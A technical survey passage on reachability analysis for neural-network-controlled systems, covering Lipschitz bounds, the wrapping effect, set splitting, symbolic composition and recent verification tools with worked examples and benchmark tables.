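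The theorem requires a continuously differentiable map whose derivative can produce motion in every direction of the state space. This rules out most ReLU controllers, since the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero. It also rules out a box as the initial set, because no ball inside the box can touch its corners, but the analyst can enclose the box in a slightly larger one with rounded corners. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) extends the approach to loops with bounded disturbances. Its algorithm samples points on a sphere, each of which determines one extreme trajectory. The smoothness of the hull's boundary again gives a tighter error bound than Ls.

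### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

All these guarantees depend on a valid Lipschitz constant L. For a single layer, the bound is the norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent never increase the distance between two inputs, and the sigmoid shrinks it to at most a quarter. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a valid constant for the network.

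The product of the layers' norms is usually far too large, because it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Both norms are 10, so their product is 100. But the two layers together multiply each coordinate by 1, so the true constant is 1, with or without ReLUs in between.

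Bounding the network and the plant separately loosens the bound further. In the one-neuron loop, x − ReLU(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because its slope is 1 for negative x and 0 for positive x. The state term x and the command −ReLU(x) also each have a constant of 1, so bounding them separately and adding the results gives 2. Over 50 steps, a constant of 2 would multiply the padding by about 10¹⁵.

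Semidefinite methods such as LipSDP, which Fazlyab and others introduced in 2019, can find the smaller value. Take two states that differ by d, and let a be the difference between their ReLU outputs. The slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so a lies between 0 and d, which means that a(d − a) ≥ 0. The next states differ by d − a, and

(d − a)² = d² − a² − 2a(d − a) ≤ d²

Hence L = 1. The proof works because it subtracts the constraint a(d − a) with a weight of 2. In a larger network, each neuron has its own constraint, and a semidefinite program searches for the weights that give the smallest L.

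Sampling can also be used to estimate a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant. The network is linear on each of many regions, so one can measure its slope at random points and keep the largest value. Lew and colleagues show that this gives a valid constant if at least one sample lands in every region. If there are 1,000 regions and the smallest fills a millionth of the set, their formula gives about 14 million samples for 99.9 per cent confidence. With fewer samples, the estimate may be too low, and the padding that depends on it is no longer sound.

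### Searching only where it matters

A uniform grid spends most of its samples far from the extremes of the reachable set. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use the Lipschitz constant in a branch-and-bound search instead. To find one face of the next enclosure, they minimise a linear function J of the next state over the current box. The value of J at the box's centre is an upper bound on the minimum. A lower bound is

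J(centre) − (L/2) × (length of the box's diagonal)

because no point is further than half a diagonal from the centre. The algorithm repeatedly splits the boxes with the lowest lower bounds along their longest side. It discards any box whose lower bound exceeds the best upper bound found so far, and it stops when the two overall bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

In the one-neuron loop, with J equal to the next state and L = 1, the first split gives [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. The lower bound on J over [0, 1] is −0.5. Splitting [−1, 0] gives a half centred at −0.75, where J is also −0.75. This is below −0.5, so the algorithm can discard everything above zero. That takes three evaluations after the first split, or four if the algorithm evaluates both new halves.

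This method is sound at any tolerance, and its guarantee is deterministic. Simulations affect only its efficiency. Entesari and colleagues use them to rotate the boxes to fit the reachable set more closely and to supply good initial upper bounds. They compute L for the plant and network together, so the state and the command can cancel as in the example above.

They tested the method on a double integrator for five steps, using a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The low-L network in the table is a second controller trained to have a smaller Lipschitz constant.

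| Tolerance | Time | Branches | Branches, low-L network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 s | 1,100 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 s | 4,300 | 1,500 |
| 0.001 | 1.52 s | 8,800 | 2,900 |

Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 required eight times as many branches, whereas a uniform grid in two dimensions would need 10,000 times as many points. On the same problem, Reach-LP with splitting took 0.89 seconds and Reach-SDP took 2.01 seconds. Entesari and colleagues also analysed a quadrotor model with six state variables for 12 steps, but from a very small initial set in which the velocities varied by only 0.0002. They designed the method for low-dimensional inputs, because splitting a box finely in every direction still takes a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the dimension.

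### Replacing the network with a polynomial

A Lipschitz constant can also bound the error of a simplified controller. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, replace the network with a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted average of the network's values on a grid. For one input x between 0 and 1 and degree d, it is

B(x) = Σ N(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ (1 − x)^(d−k), with k running from 0 to d

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. The tool rescales other input ranges to this interval. The formula needs no derivatives, so it works for ReLU, sigmoid and mixed networks alike. The polynomial then goes into a Taylor model of the plant, together with an interval that covers the approximation error.

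For a ReLU on [−1, 1], the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial has grid values 0, 0 and 1. It is the same quadratic as in Kochdumper and colleagues' curved band, and its largest error is 0.25. The general theorem for Bernstein polynomials gives an error bound of 0.71, using only L, the degree and the width of the interval. That bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the degree, so reducing it to 0.01 would require degree 10,000.

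Huang and colleagues therefore compute a second bound. They divide the input box into small pieces, measure the error at the centre of each piece and add L times its diagonal. The added term covers the points between the centres, because the polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as the network. With 100 pieces, the bound for the ReLU falls to 0.265. The check is deterministic and sound, although it uses samples.

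The ReachNN paper tests its tool on six plants, with four controllers each, and compares it with two tools that handle only certain kinds of network. The reported times are for the verified cases.

| Controllers | ReachNN | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 of 6, 128–7,842 s | Sherlock: 6 of 6, 3–139 s |
| Sigmoid or tanh | 6 of 12, 244–1,481 s | Verisig: 6 of 12, 7–35 s |
| Mixed | 4 of 6, 108–10,032 s | neither applies |

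ReachNN is general but slow. Its error bounds are also much larger than the polynomials' actual errors. For one plant, the measured errors on a box 0.2 wide were around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks, while the bounds used in the proofs were between 0.009 and 0.02.

A large Lipschitz constant L makes the method unusable. For a pendulum on a cart, one controller had a Lipschitz bound of 874.5, and the analysis failed by the tenth of 25 steps. Huang and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the old one, penalizing the product of the layer norms, and reduced the bound to 14.7. To keep the sampling term at 0.01, their formula requires splitting the initial box, which is 0.05 wide in each of four coordinates, into about 6 × 10¹⁵ pieces for the old network and 5 × 10⁸ for the new one. The enclosures became much tighter, but any proof then applies only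 to the new controller.

### Learning the bound from simulations

Computing L requires access to the network's weights and the plant's equations. Carmakers often have only a simulator, built from code, diagrams and lookup tables. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, therefore estimate from simulations how fast runs separate. Their tool, DryVR, looks for constants K and γ such that any two runs x and y satisfy

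|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ K e^(γt) |x(0) − y(0)|

Dividing by the initial distance and taking logarithms turns this into a problem about straight lines:

ln( |x(t) − y(t)| / |x(0) − y(0)| ) ≤ ln K + γt

Each pair of simulated runs gives one point for every recorded time, with t on the horizontal axis and the left-hand side on the vertical axis. DryVR needs a line that lies above all the points. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) describes finding this line as learning a linear separator in two dimensions.

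Suppose the highest points correspond to a ratio of 1.5 at time 1 and 0.8 at time 4, and the line through them lies above all the other points. Then γ is about −0.21 and K is about 1.85. Around a simulated run, DryVR would draw a tube that encloses all runs starting within 0.1 of it, and the tube's radius at time 4 would be 0.08. The tube can shrink because the bound describes the distance after the whole elapsed time. A bound of the form L^T never shrinks if even one step can stretch distances.

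The guarantee is statistical because the line comes from a finite number of random pairs. A classical result in learning theory shows that, with high confidence, a line fitted to enough pairs also lies above all but a small fraction of new points. Fan and colleagues found that 15 to 20 simulations typically gave a bound that held for nearly 100 per cent of simulations. The exceptions matter for a safety proof because a tube based on the learned line could leave out a reachable collision. For example, if a controller brakes on one side of a threshold and coasts on the other, two almost identical starts can separate quickly, but random pairs may rarely be that close together and on opposite sides of the threshold.

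Fan and colleagues therefore call DryVR's reachability algorithm sound provided the learned bound is correct. They also assume exact simulations, though the tool could use simulations with proven error bounds instead. For each of its automotive benchmarks, which included emergency braking and lane merging, DryVR either verified the system or found a counterexample within a few minutes.

If there is no simulator either, the analyst must work from recorded data. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*, Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2020) fit a linear model to noisy measurements of a nonlinear system and propagate a zonotope through it. At every step they enlarge the zonotope to cover the noise and the model's largest errors on the data. They then add L·s in every coordinate, where L is the system's Lipschitz constant and s is the largest distance from any possible combination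 of state and command to the nearest data point. The result is an enclosure if L and s are correct. Any two measurements that differ by more than the noise allows give a lower bound on L, but an upper bound has to come from knowledge of the system.

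## Why does the enclosure grow over time?

An enclosure can grow because the closed loop spreads its states apart, or because the analysis method includes states that the loop cannot reach. Only the second cause is a fault of the method.

The enclosure can grow a lot even when the analysis is exact, because the system itself can drive nearby states apart. Suppose a network steers a robot left around an obstacle from some starting positions and right from others. Two starts a centimetre apart can then end up metres apart, and a correct enclosure has to contain both end states. A simpler example is the rule next x = 1.1x, which turns the interval [−1, 1] into roughly [−117, 117] after 50 steps. An exact analysis gives the same interval, so no better method could shrink it.

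Researchers measure spurious growth by comparing the enclosure with the true reachable set. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, divide the enclosure's size by the true set's size, so a perfect enclosure scores 1. Everett and colleagues subtract 1 from this ratio, so a perfect enclosure scores 0. Neither team can compute the true set, so both use the smallest box around many simulated states (a million in Sidrane and Tumova's case). The simulations may miss the most extreme states, which would make the measured error slightly too high. But the box also includes unreachable corners around a curved set, which hides some of the error.

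### Wrapping

Suppose a plant turns its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and a tool encloses the states in an axis-aligned box. The initial set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. After one step its corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2 from the origin, so the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. At the next step the tool turns this larger box, including the corners that no run ever visits, and fits another box around the result. After eight steps the true set has made a full turn and is the initial square again, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as that square and has 256 times its area.

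Refitting a simple shape around the computed set at every step causes this growth, which is called the wrapping effect. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, attribute it to repeatedly over-approximating sets that are already over-approximations. It can occur without nonlinearity, noise or a neural network, but it depends on the shape used. A zonotope can represent the turned square exactly, so it causes no wrapping in this example unless the tool prunes the zonotope's vectors or converts it to another shape.

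A turn of θ degrees, for θ between 0 and 90, widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. The table shows how much wider the box is after one full turn.

| Steps per full turn | Angle per step | Growth in width |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 12 | 30° | 42 |
| 360 | 1° | 480 |

With ever smaller steps, the growth approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

The wrapping effect has been known since the early days of interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. Ramon Moore developed the technique in a 1962 doctoral thesis and used it to compute guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. Moore noticed that the bounds could become extremely loose even on simple problems, and in the 1960s proposed rotating the coordinate axes with the solution to limit the effect. Rudolf Lohner's program from the 1980s also tried to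 limit wrapping, and it became a standard tool for these calculations.

*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) distinguishes overestimation due to wrapping from overestimation due to cancellation and to dependence between variables. Neumaier writes that interval techniques could not solve some problems in celestial mechanics until Martin Berz's group applied Taylor models to them. A highlight was a verified calculation of asteroid motion in 2001.

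Wrapping can also happen inside the network, where each layer acts like a time step. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers in a trained network. Interval bounds work reasonably well during training to make a network robust, but they fail to certify networks trained in the ordinary way. The cruise controller has five layers and issues fifty commands, so an analysis that used only intervals would pass through 250 layers in a row.

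### Treating state and command as independent

A second cause of spurious growth is losing the link between the state and the command. Take a plant with one state variable and a linear controller:

next x = x + u,  u = −0.5x

Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller sets u = −0.5x. The next state is then 0.5x, so the interval [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool that treats x and u as independent adds the intervals [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the true half-width is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the computed half-width is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

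All the growth in this example comes from combinations of state and command that never occur, such as x = 1 with u = 0.5. There is no wrapping, because an interval fits a one-dimensional set exactly. There is also no relaxation error, because the controller is linear and the tool uses the exact range of commands.

A stronger controller can make the enclosure grow faster. With u = −kx, each step multiplies the width of the true set by |1 − k| and the width of the computed set by 1 + k. For k = 1, the controller brings every state to zero in one step, but the enclosure doubles in width at every step.

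Computing the range of the commands more precisely does not remove this error. In Everett and colleagues' experiments, an earlier method that used simulations to refine this range had about a ninth of CL-CROWN's error. It still had 44 times Reach-LP's error and took about 50 times as long.

A method that preserves the link within a step can still lose the dependence between the state variables from one step to the next. When Reach-LP puts a box around the next set, it discards any relation between, say, position and speed, so the next step starts without that relation.

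### Wider sets and looser relaxations

Relaxation error also compounds, because a wider set makes the bounds on a nonlinear function looser, and looser bounds make the next set wider. Consider a ReLU whose input range is centred on 1. For the range [0.1, 1.9], the neuron is stable and the zonotope method adds no error. Once the range extends below 0, the neuron is undecided and the method encloses its graph in a band. The height of this band grows quickly as the range widens, from 0.42 for [−0.5, 2.5] to 1.33 for [−2, 4].

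Smooth functions can produce a tipping point. Suppose the closed loop follows the rule

next x = 0.5 sin x

A tool encloses it by linearising around zero and bounding what is left over with the second derivative, which is never larger than 0.5 in size. If the current interval is [−r, r], the next half-width is

next r = 0.5r + 0.25r²

The enclosure shrinks when r is below 2, so a half-width of 1.8 falls to 0.31 after eight steps. When r is above 2, the squared term makes the enclosure grow. A half-width of 2.2 rises to 2.31, then 2.49, and reaches about 78 by the eighth step. In both cases, the true states are within [−0.5, 0.5] after the first step.

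Plain interval arithmetic would have given [−0.5, 0.5] immediately, because a sine stays between −1 and 1. Neumaier warns that over sufficiently wide boxes, Taylor forms usually overestimate heavily and may do worse than naive interval evaluation. They do much better over narrow boxes, because their overestimation shrinks with the square of the width.

Even a physical limit can loosen the enclosure. If a motor has a maximum force, the plant reduces any larger command to that maximum. Everett and colleagues represent this by adding two layers of ReLUs to the network, which reproduce the limit exactly for any single state. But the tool has to relax these ReLUs as well, so a limit that restricts the motion can add to the error.

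### How errors build up from step to step

All these errors pass from one step to the next. To calculate how they build up, let e(t) be the largest distance from any state in the enclosure to the nearest state that the loop can reach at time t. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of one step of the closed loop, and let δ be the most error the method adds in one step.

Pick any state y in the enclosure at time t. Some reachable state x lies within e(t) of it, and after one exact step the two are at most L·e(t) apart. The computed set extends at most δ beyond the exact image of the enclosure. Therefore

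e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + δ

If the analysis starts with the exact initial set, e(0) is zero, and applying the inequality T times gives

e(T) ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = δ(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1, the bound is δT. With δ = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is about 11.6 for L = 1.1 and 0.5 for L = 1. For L = 0.9, it stays below 0.1 no matter how many steps there are.

When L is above 1, early errors contribute most to the final error. With L = 1.1, the 0.01 added in the first step grows to 1.07 by the fiftieth, while the 0.01 added in the fiftieth step is still 0.01. The first ten steps account for 62 per cent of the total error at that point. Sidrane and Tumova's algorithm is therefore designed to keep the early sets tight.

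Assuming a constant δ often underestimates the error, because wrapping, losing the link between the state and the control input, and many relaxations add an amount that depends on the enclosure's size. If a method adds a fraction κ of the current half-width at every step, the error is multiplied by up to L + κ per step instead of L. In the example with u = −0.5x, L is 0.5 and κ is 1, which gives the factor of 1.5. If L is 0.9, a κ of 0.05 keeps the factor below 1, but a κ of 0.2 raises it to 1.1, and the enclosure can then grow without limit even though the true reachable set is shrinking.

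### What contraction can and cannot do

A loop is contracting if its runs approach each other over time, so that L is below 1. Old errors then shrink toward zero, and the total error settles at the level where each step removes as much error as it adds.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a continuous-time version for the box method that simulates a lower and an upper corner. Without disturbances, and with a command that the network updates continuously, the distance from a real run to the corners of the box is at most

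e^(ct)·w + ℓ·ε·(e^(ct) − 1)/c

Here w is the initial distance, ε is the largest error in the bounds on the network, ℓ bounds how strongly the plant responds to an error in the command, and c is the rate at which the boxes expand or contract. Disturbances add another term of the same form as the second. If c is negative, the first term decays to zero and the second levels off at ℓε/|c|, so imprecise network bounds leave a permanent margin.

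The loop can contract while its boxes expand. For a linear system, c comes from the rows of its matrix: take each row's diagonal entry, add the absolute values of the other entries, and keep the largest result. The steady rotation x′ = y, y′ = −x has c = 0 + 1 = 1. Over one full turn, which takes a time of 2π, its box grows by e^(2π), the same 535 as before. Now add damping:

x′ = −0.5x + y,  y′ = −x − 0.5y

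Every run spirals inwards, and after one turn it is at 4 per cent of its original distance from the origin. But c is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the box becomes 23 times as wide over the same turn. The box would shrink only if the damping were stronger than the rotation.

Estimating c can also lose the link between state and command. Because c is hard to compute for a loop with a large network, Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simpler upper bound, which is the plant's own rate plus ℓ times a Lipschitz constant of the bounds on the network. For the plant x′ = u with the controller u = −x, runs converge with a rate of −1, but the simpler bound gives 0 + 1 = +1. A Lipschitz constant limits how strongly the controller reacts but not in which direction, so the formula cannot account for the controller's stabilising effect.

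### Why more frequent commands can hurt

A shorter control period often improves the real system, because the network reacts sooner. It also makes the plant's motion over one period easier to bound. But the analysis needs more steps to cover the same time, and the enclosure can end up larger.

How the control period affects the enclosure's growth depends on how the error per step changes with the period. An error in the command moves the state roughly in proportion to how long the plant holds that command. Halving the period roughly halves the error this adds at each step but doubles the number of steps, so the total stays about the same.

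Refitting errors may not shrink in this way. If pruning a zonotope or converting it to another shape enlarges the set by 2 per cent at each command, these enlargements multiply to a factor of 2.7 after 50 commands and about 20,000 after 500. Errors of fixed size can also accumulate. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the recursion gives a bound of 0.5 after 50 steps and 5 after 500.

Wrapping and a lost link lie between these cases, because smaller steps increase the growth only up to a limit. In the rotation example, dividing a full turn into 360 steps instead of 8 raises the growth factor from 16 to 480, but even smaller steps cannot raise it above 535. The same happens with the controller u = −0.5x if the plant applies each command for a tenth of the time. A hundred short steps then replace the ten long ones, and each multiplies the computed half-width by 1.05, for a total factor of 131 instead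 of 58. Even shorter steps cannot raise this factor above e⁵, or about 148.

### How fast enclosures grow in experiments

Everett and colleagues plotted the error at every step for their double integrator and found that it grew over time for all the methods. The table gives their published errors for the five-step problem. The last column converts each error into an average growth factor for the ratio of areas, assuming that the published figure is the error of the fifth set. Methods marked "16 pieces" split the initial set and analyse the pieces separately.

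| Method | Link between state and command | Error | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | lost | 654,556 | 14.6 |
| Simulation-guided ranges | lost | 70,218 | 9.3 |
| Reach-LP | kept | 1,590 | 4.4 |
| Reach-SDP | kept | 207 | 2.9 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | kept | 34 | 2.0 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | kept | 12 | 1.7 |

Small differences in growth per step compound into large ones. CL-CROWN's ratio grows by a factor about 3.3 times as large per step as Reach-LP's, which produces the 400-fold difference between their errors after five steps. Even a growth factor of 1.7 per step, if it persisted, would push the ratio above 10¹¹ after 50 steps.

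These ratios probably exaggerate the practical problem. The network imitates a controller that steers the system to the origin, so the true set should shrink over time, and even a modest margin around a tiny set gives a very large ratio. Whether the margin matters depends on how close the unsafe set is, so a ratio of 1,000 may be harmless and a ratio of 1.1 can be too large.

Rober and How used enclosures to check whether a double integrator stays out of a forbidden region for 30 steps. A network with three hidden layers sends it a new command every 0.2 seconds. When they computed each set from the previous one, the enclosure overlapped the forbidden region at the fifth step. The overlap disappeared when they computed the fifth set directly from the initial set, so all of it was spurious.

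Harapanahalli and colleagues' results let us isolate the effect of relaxation error. Their model car has four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, which issues a command every 0.25 seconds. The initial box is 0.2 wide in both position coordinates and 0.02 wide in heading and speed, so its volume is 0.000016. They split this box into 256 pieces in two runs of a non-adaptive method. Each group of 16 pieces shared one set of bounds on the network in the first run, while each piece had its own set in the second.

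After five commands, the box around the final set had a volume of 1.988 in the first run and 0.803 in the second, which used tighter bounds on the network. Both boxes contain every reachable state, so at least about 60 per cent of the larger box is unreachable, and the looser bounds caused that excess. The second run took 4.3 seconds, compared with 1.9 for the first. The published results do not include the volume of the true set, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining 0.803 is also excess.

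### When the enclosure does not grow

Some closed loops cause no spurious growth. If the plant is linear and every ReLU stays on one side of its corner for the whole enclosure, the loop follows a single linear rule. A zonotope then gives the exact reachable set at every step, provided the tool does not prune the zonotope's vectors or make rounding errors. The set may still grow, but only as much as the real states spread.

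If a system is monotone, two simulations give the tightest possible box around its reachable states at every later time. Jafarpour and colleagues explain that a monotone system preserves order, so a run that starts with larger values than another in every coordinate keeps larger values in every coordinate. Runs from the lower and upper corners of the initial box therefore bound all the others, and no smaller box would work because both corners are possible starting states. The box may include unreachable states, but they do not make later boxes any looser.

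In other loops, the method does add spurious states, but the contraction is strong enough to stop the enclosure from growing. For example, if the next x is 0.9x and the method adds 0.01 on each side, the initial interval [−1, 1] becomes [−0.91, 0.91], and the half-width keeps falling towards 0.1. The true set shrinks towards a point, so the ratio of the enclosure's width to the true set's width grows without bound, even though the enclosure keeps shrinking.

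A shrinking enclosure can also bound the state for all time. In this example, the first step shows that every state in [−1, 1] moves to a state in [−1, 1]. The same argument applies at every later step, so a state that starts in that interval never leaves it.

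## How can the growth be held back, and at what cost?

The remedy for spurious growth depends on its cause. Smaller sets allow tighter relaxations, and fitting a shape less often reduces wrapping. Both take extra time and memory, so much recent work is about where in the analysis to use them.

### Cutting the set into pieces

Splitting is sound because the enclosures of the pieces together still contain every reachable state. Under the earlier rule, next x = 0.5 sin x, an enclosure with a half-width of 2.2 grows without limit. Cutting it once at zero gives two pieces, each with a half-width of 1.1. If the tool linearises around the middle of each piece, the two enclosures together cover about [−1, 1] after one step. This combined enclosure has a half-width of about 1, below the tipping point of 2, so it shrinks from then on without further cuts.

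Splitting also reduces wrapping, but less efficiently. In the rotation example with eight steps per turn, the square is 2 wide and its box ends up 32 wide. Cutting the square into 100 small squares reduces the total width to 5.

Splitting a set into k parts along each of its n dimensions produces kⁿ pieces. Ten parts per dimension make 100 pieces in two dimensions and a million in six. Rober and How encountered this growth with a simulated ground robot that drives past two round obstacles. The robot has only three state variables, and its network has hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons. With uniform splitting, which cuts each dimension into equal parts, they needed 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 pieces to verify 52 steps, a pattern they found by trial and error. The analysis computed 33,696 sets in 540 seconds and used all 32 GB of the computer's memory.

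Simulation-guided splitting avoids cuts that would not help. The tool simulates many runs and puts a box around their end states. If the enclosure of a piece already lies inside that box, cutting the piece cannot shrink the overall result, so the tool cuts a piece whose enclosure extends outside the box. The simulations affect only where the tool cuts, so the result is sound no matter how few runs it simulates.

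Harapanahalli and colleagues also choose when to cut. At each control step, their contraction-guided algorithm follows a box for a fraction of the control period and measures how fast it widens. A box that widens by 3 per cent in the first tenth of the period would, at that rate, be 34 per cent wider by the end. If the predicted width exceeds the user's limit, the algorithm returns to the start of the period and cuts the box there. The new pieces can reuse the larger box's bounds on the network, so the algorithm can cut without analysing the network again. On one benchmark, it improved accuracy by 33 per cent over earlier splitting methods in a quarter of the time.

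### Composing several steps

A tool can avoid much of the wrapping by fitting a shape less often. Symbolic analysis does this by writing several turns of the loop as one formula, such as f(f(f(x))), and bounding that formula directly over the starting set. The ordinary step-by-step method is called concrete analysis. In the rotation example, the symbolic box after eight steps is exactly the initial square.

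Relaxation error remains because the tool still has to bound every neuron and every nonlinear plant term in each copy of the loop. The formula also gets longer with every step. For the ground robot, the last set depends on 52 copies of the network, with 3,640 hidden neurons in total. Rober and How's computer ran out of memory after 40 symbolic sets and 390 seconds.

Sidrane and Tumova estimate that composing n steps with m yes-or-no choices each can take time proportional to 2^(nm) for solvers that search over those choices.

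### Choosing which steps to compose

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) mixes symbolic and concrete steps. It first rewrites the plant using functions of one variable. If a car's motion depends on v cos ψ, its speed times the cosine of its heading, *OVERT* introduces a new variable w = cos ψ, shifts v and w so that both are positive, and replaces their product with exp(log v + log w). It then encloses each one-variable function between two chains of straight segments.

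A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so the whole loop can be written as a mixed-integer linear program. The solver finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable, over one step or several at once. OVERT uses long symbolic jumps to get tight sets at a few chosen times and concrete steps to fill in the sets between them. Each jump starts from the result of the previous one, so wrapping occurs once per jump instead of once per step. The user must choose the jump length.

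The schedule of symbolic jumps can decide whether the proof succeeds. On the ground robot, Rober and How tried a fixed schedule with a symbolic jump every ten steps. The analysis took 9.7 seconds, but two of the late reachable sets overlapped an obstacle, so the proof failed. Of the jump lengths they tried between 6 and 24, only a length of 8 worked.

Their own method, constraint-aware refinement, takes concrete steps until a set overlaps the unsafe region, because an oversized set does no harm in open space. It then recomputes that set symbolically from an earlier one, going back to the initial set in several jumps if necessary. On the robot problem, concrete steps were enough up to step 35. The proof took 9.3 seconds, and the method succeeded with every maximum jump length they tried from 8 upwards.

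Rober and How then enlarged both obstacles to see how large an increase each method could handle. The fixed schedule failed when the radii grew by just 0.002. Uniform splitting still worked with an increase of 0.11, and constraint-aware refinement with jumps of up to 24 steps still worked with 0.29. No method that encloses the states in boxes could have worked beyond 0.33.

Sidrane and Tumova's heuristic, TTT, starts from a time budget instead. It analyses one step from the initial set, then two, then three, always symbolically. After each analysis, it uses the time taken so far to estimate whether a longer one would fit in the budget. If not, it covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of roughly the length it has reached. The initial symbolic analyses keep the early sets tight.

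The table shows their results for a model car with a 100-neuron controller. They measure error as the ratio of enclosure size to simulated size, with volumes summed over all steps.

| Schedule | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete steps only | 10.3 s | 37.7 |
| Hand-tuned mixture | 400 s | 4.90 |
| TTT | 117 s | 3.89 |

A larger budget usually gives tighter sets, but not always. TTT also does not take the unsafe set into account, so it may use its budget to tighten sets that are far from any obstacle.

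### Polyhedral enclosures

Rewriting a plant in one-variable functions adds an auxiliary variable for each operation. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds each equation of the plant as a function of several variables. The method lays a grid over the current set and stores a lower and an upper bound on the function at every grid point. It connects these bounds with flat facets, which are triangles when the function has two variables. It adds two functions by adding their stored bounds, and multiplies them by using the most extreme values in each grid cell, which is looser. The integer program then uses yes-or-no variables to select the facet above the current state.

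The OvertPoly solver also leaves out parts of the plant that do not affect the variable it is bounding. In the cruise control problem, each equation involves only two or three of the six state variables. Leaving out the rest reduced the running time from 186 seconds to 12.

On a unicycle model of a car with a 500-neuron controller and 50 steps, OVERT's solver took 16,348 seconds and OvertPoly took 3,941, but OvertPoly's final set was about 60 per cent larger. The difference in speed was greater on a model of a rotating aircraft with six state variables, where OVERT's solver exceeded three hours composing three steps and OvertPoly composed 20 steps in less than three hours.

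### Working backwards from the unsafe set

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) shortens the forward analysis by adding a backward one. FABRIC encloses all states from which the system could enter the unsafe set within the last few steps. The forward sets must avoid the unsafe set, and the last forward set must also avoid this backward enclosure.

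Suppose the rule is next x = 1.1x, the horizon is 50 steps and every state above 200 is unsafe. At step 47, the states that will become unsafe by step 50 are those above 200/1.1³, or about 150. The forward analysis can therefore stop at step 47 if its enclosure is still below 150. The true set reaches only 88 by then, leaving plenty of room for error.

For a goal, the backward set must instead contain only states that are certain to reach it. FABRIC chooses a candidate box and uses forward analysis to check that every state in it reaches the goal.

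Backward analysis takes a lot of computation partly because the location of the backward set is not known in advance. The tool starts with the whole region in which the system operates, where the relaxations are loose. It then repeats the calculation inside the box it has found, where they are tighter. On the aircraft model, this made the computed backward set about 200 times smaller.

The table gives times in seconds for the largest controller in each problem.

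| Problem | Hidden neurons | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, avoid unsafe set | FABRIC, reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 3 × 200 | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 1,000 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft | 3 × 128 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

A single forward analysis checks both properties, whereas FABRIC needs two runs. The two runs take 793 seconds in total for the unicycle, which is 3.7 times faster than forward analysis alone. For the aircraft, they take about twice as long as forward analysis, and for the cart, the backward steps take far more time than they save.

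FABRIC ran only three of the unicycle's 50 steps backwards, which let it shorten the last symbolic jump from ten steps to seven. The shorter jump may explain much of the saving, since the computation a jump requires can rise steeply with its length.

### Branch and bound over the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the polyhedral enclosures but replaces the integer program with CLIPPER, a solver published in September 2026. CLIPPER treats the unrolled loop as one large neural network. For each nonlinear term of the plant, it fits one plane above the grid values and one below. It bounds the neurons with lines, as CROWN does. It then works backwards through all the steps to get linear bounds on the final state, and a graphics processor can do this for many pieces at once.

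If the bounds are too loose to verify the property, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and tries again. It can divide the range of a state variable at any time step, or split an undecided ReLU into its active and inactive cases. It uses the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each split would help, and chooses on that basis. For example, dividing the speed range at step 15 separates the runs that are fast at that step from those that are slow, and CLIPPER recomputes the later bounds for each group.

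In a test that allowed 96 pieces, cutting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the initial set, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

The next table compares running times in seconds. "Unknown" also covers runs that ended in an error.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | Hidden neurons | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 60.4 |
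| Cart | 4 | 20 | 3 × 100 | 0.7 | 562 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 500 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 | unsupported | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 | unknown | unsupported | unknown |
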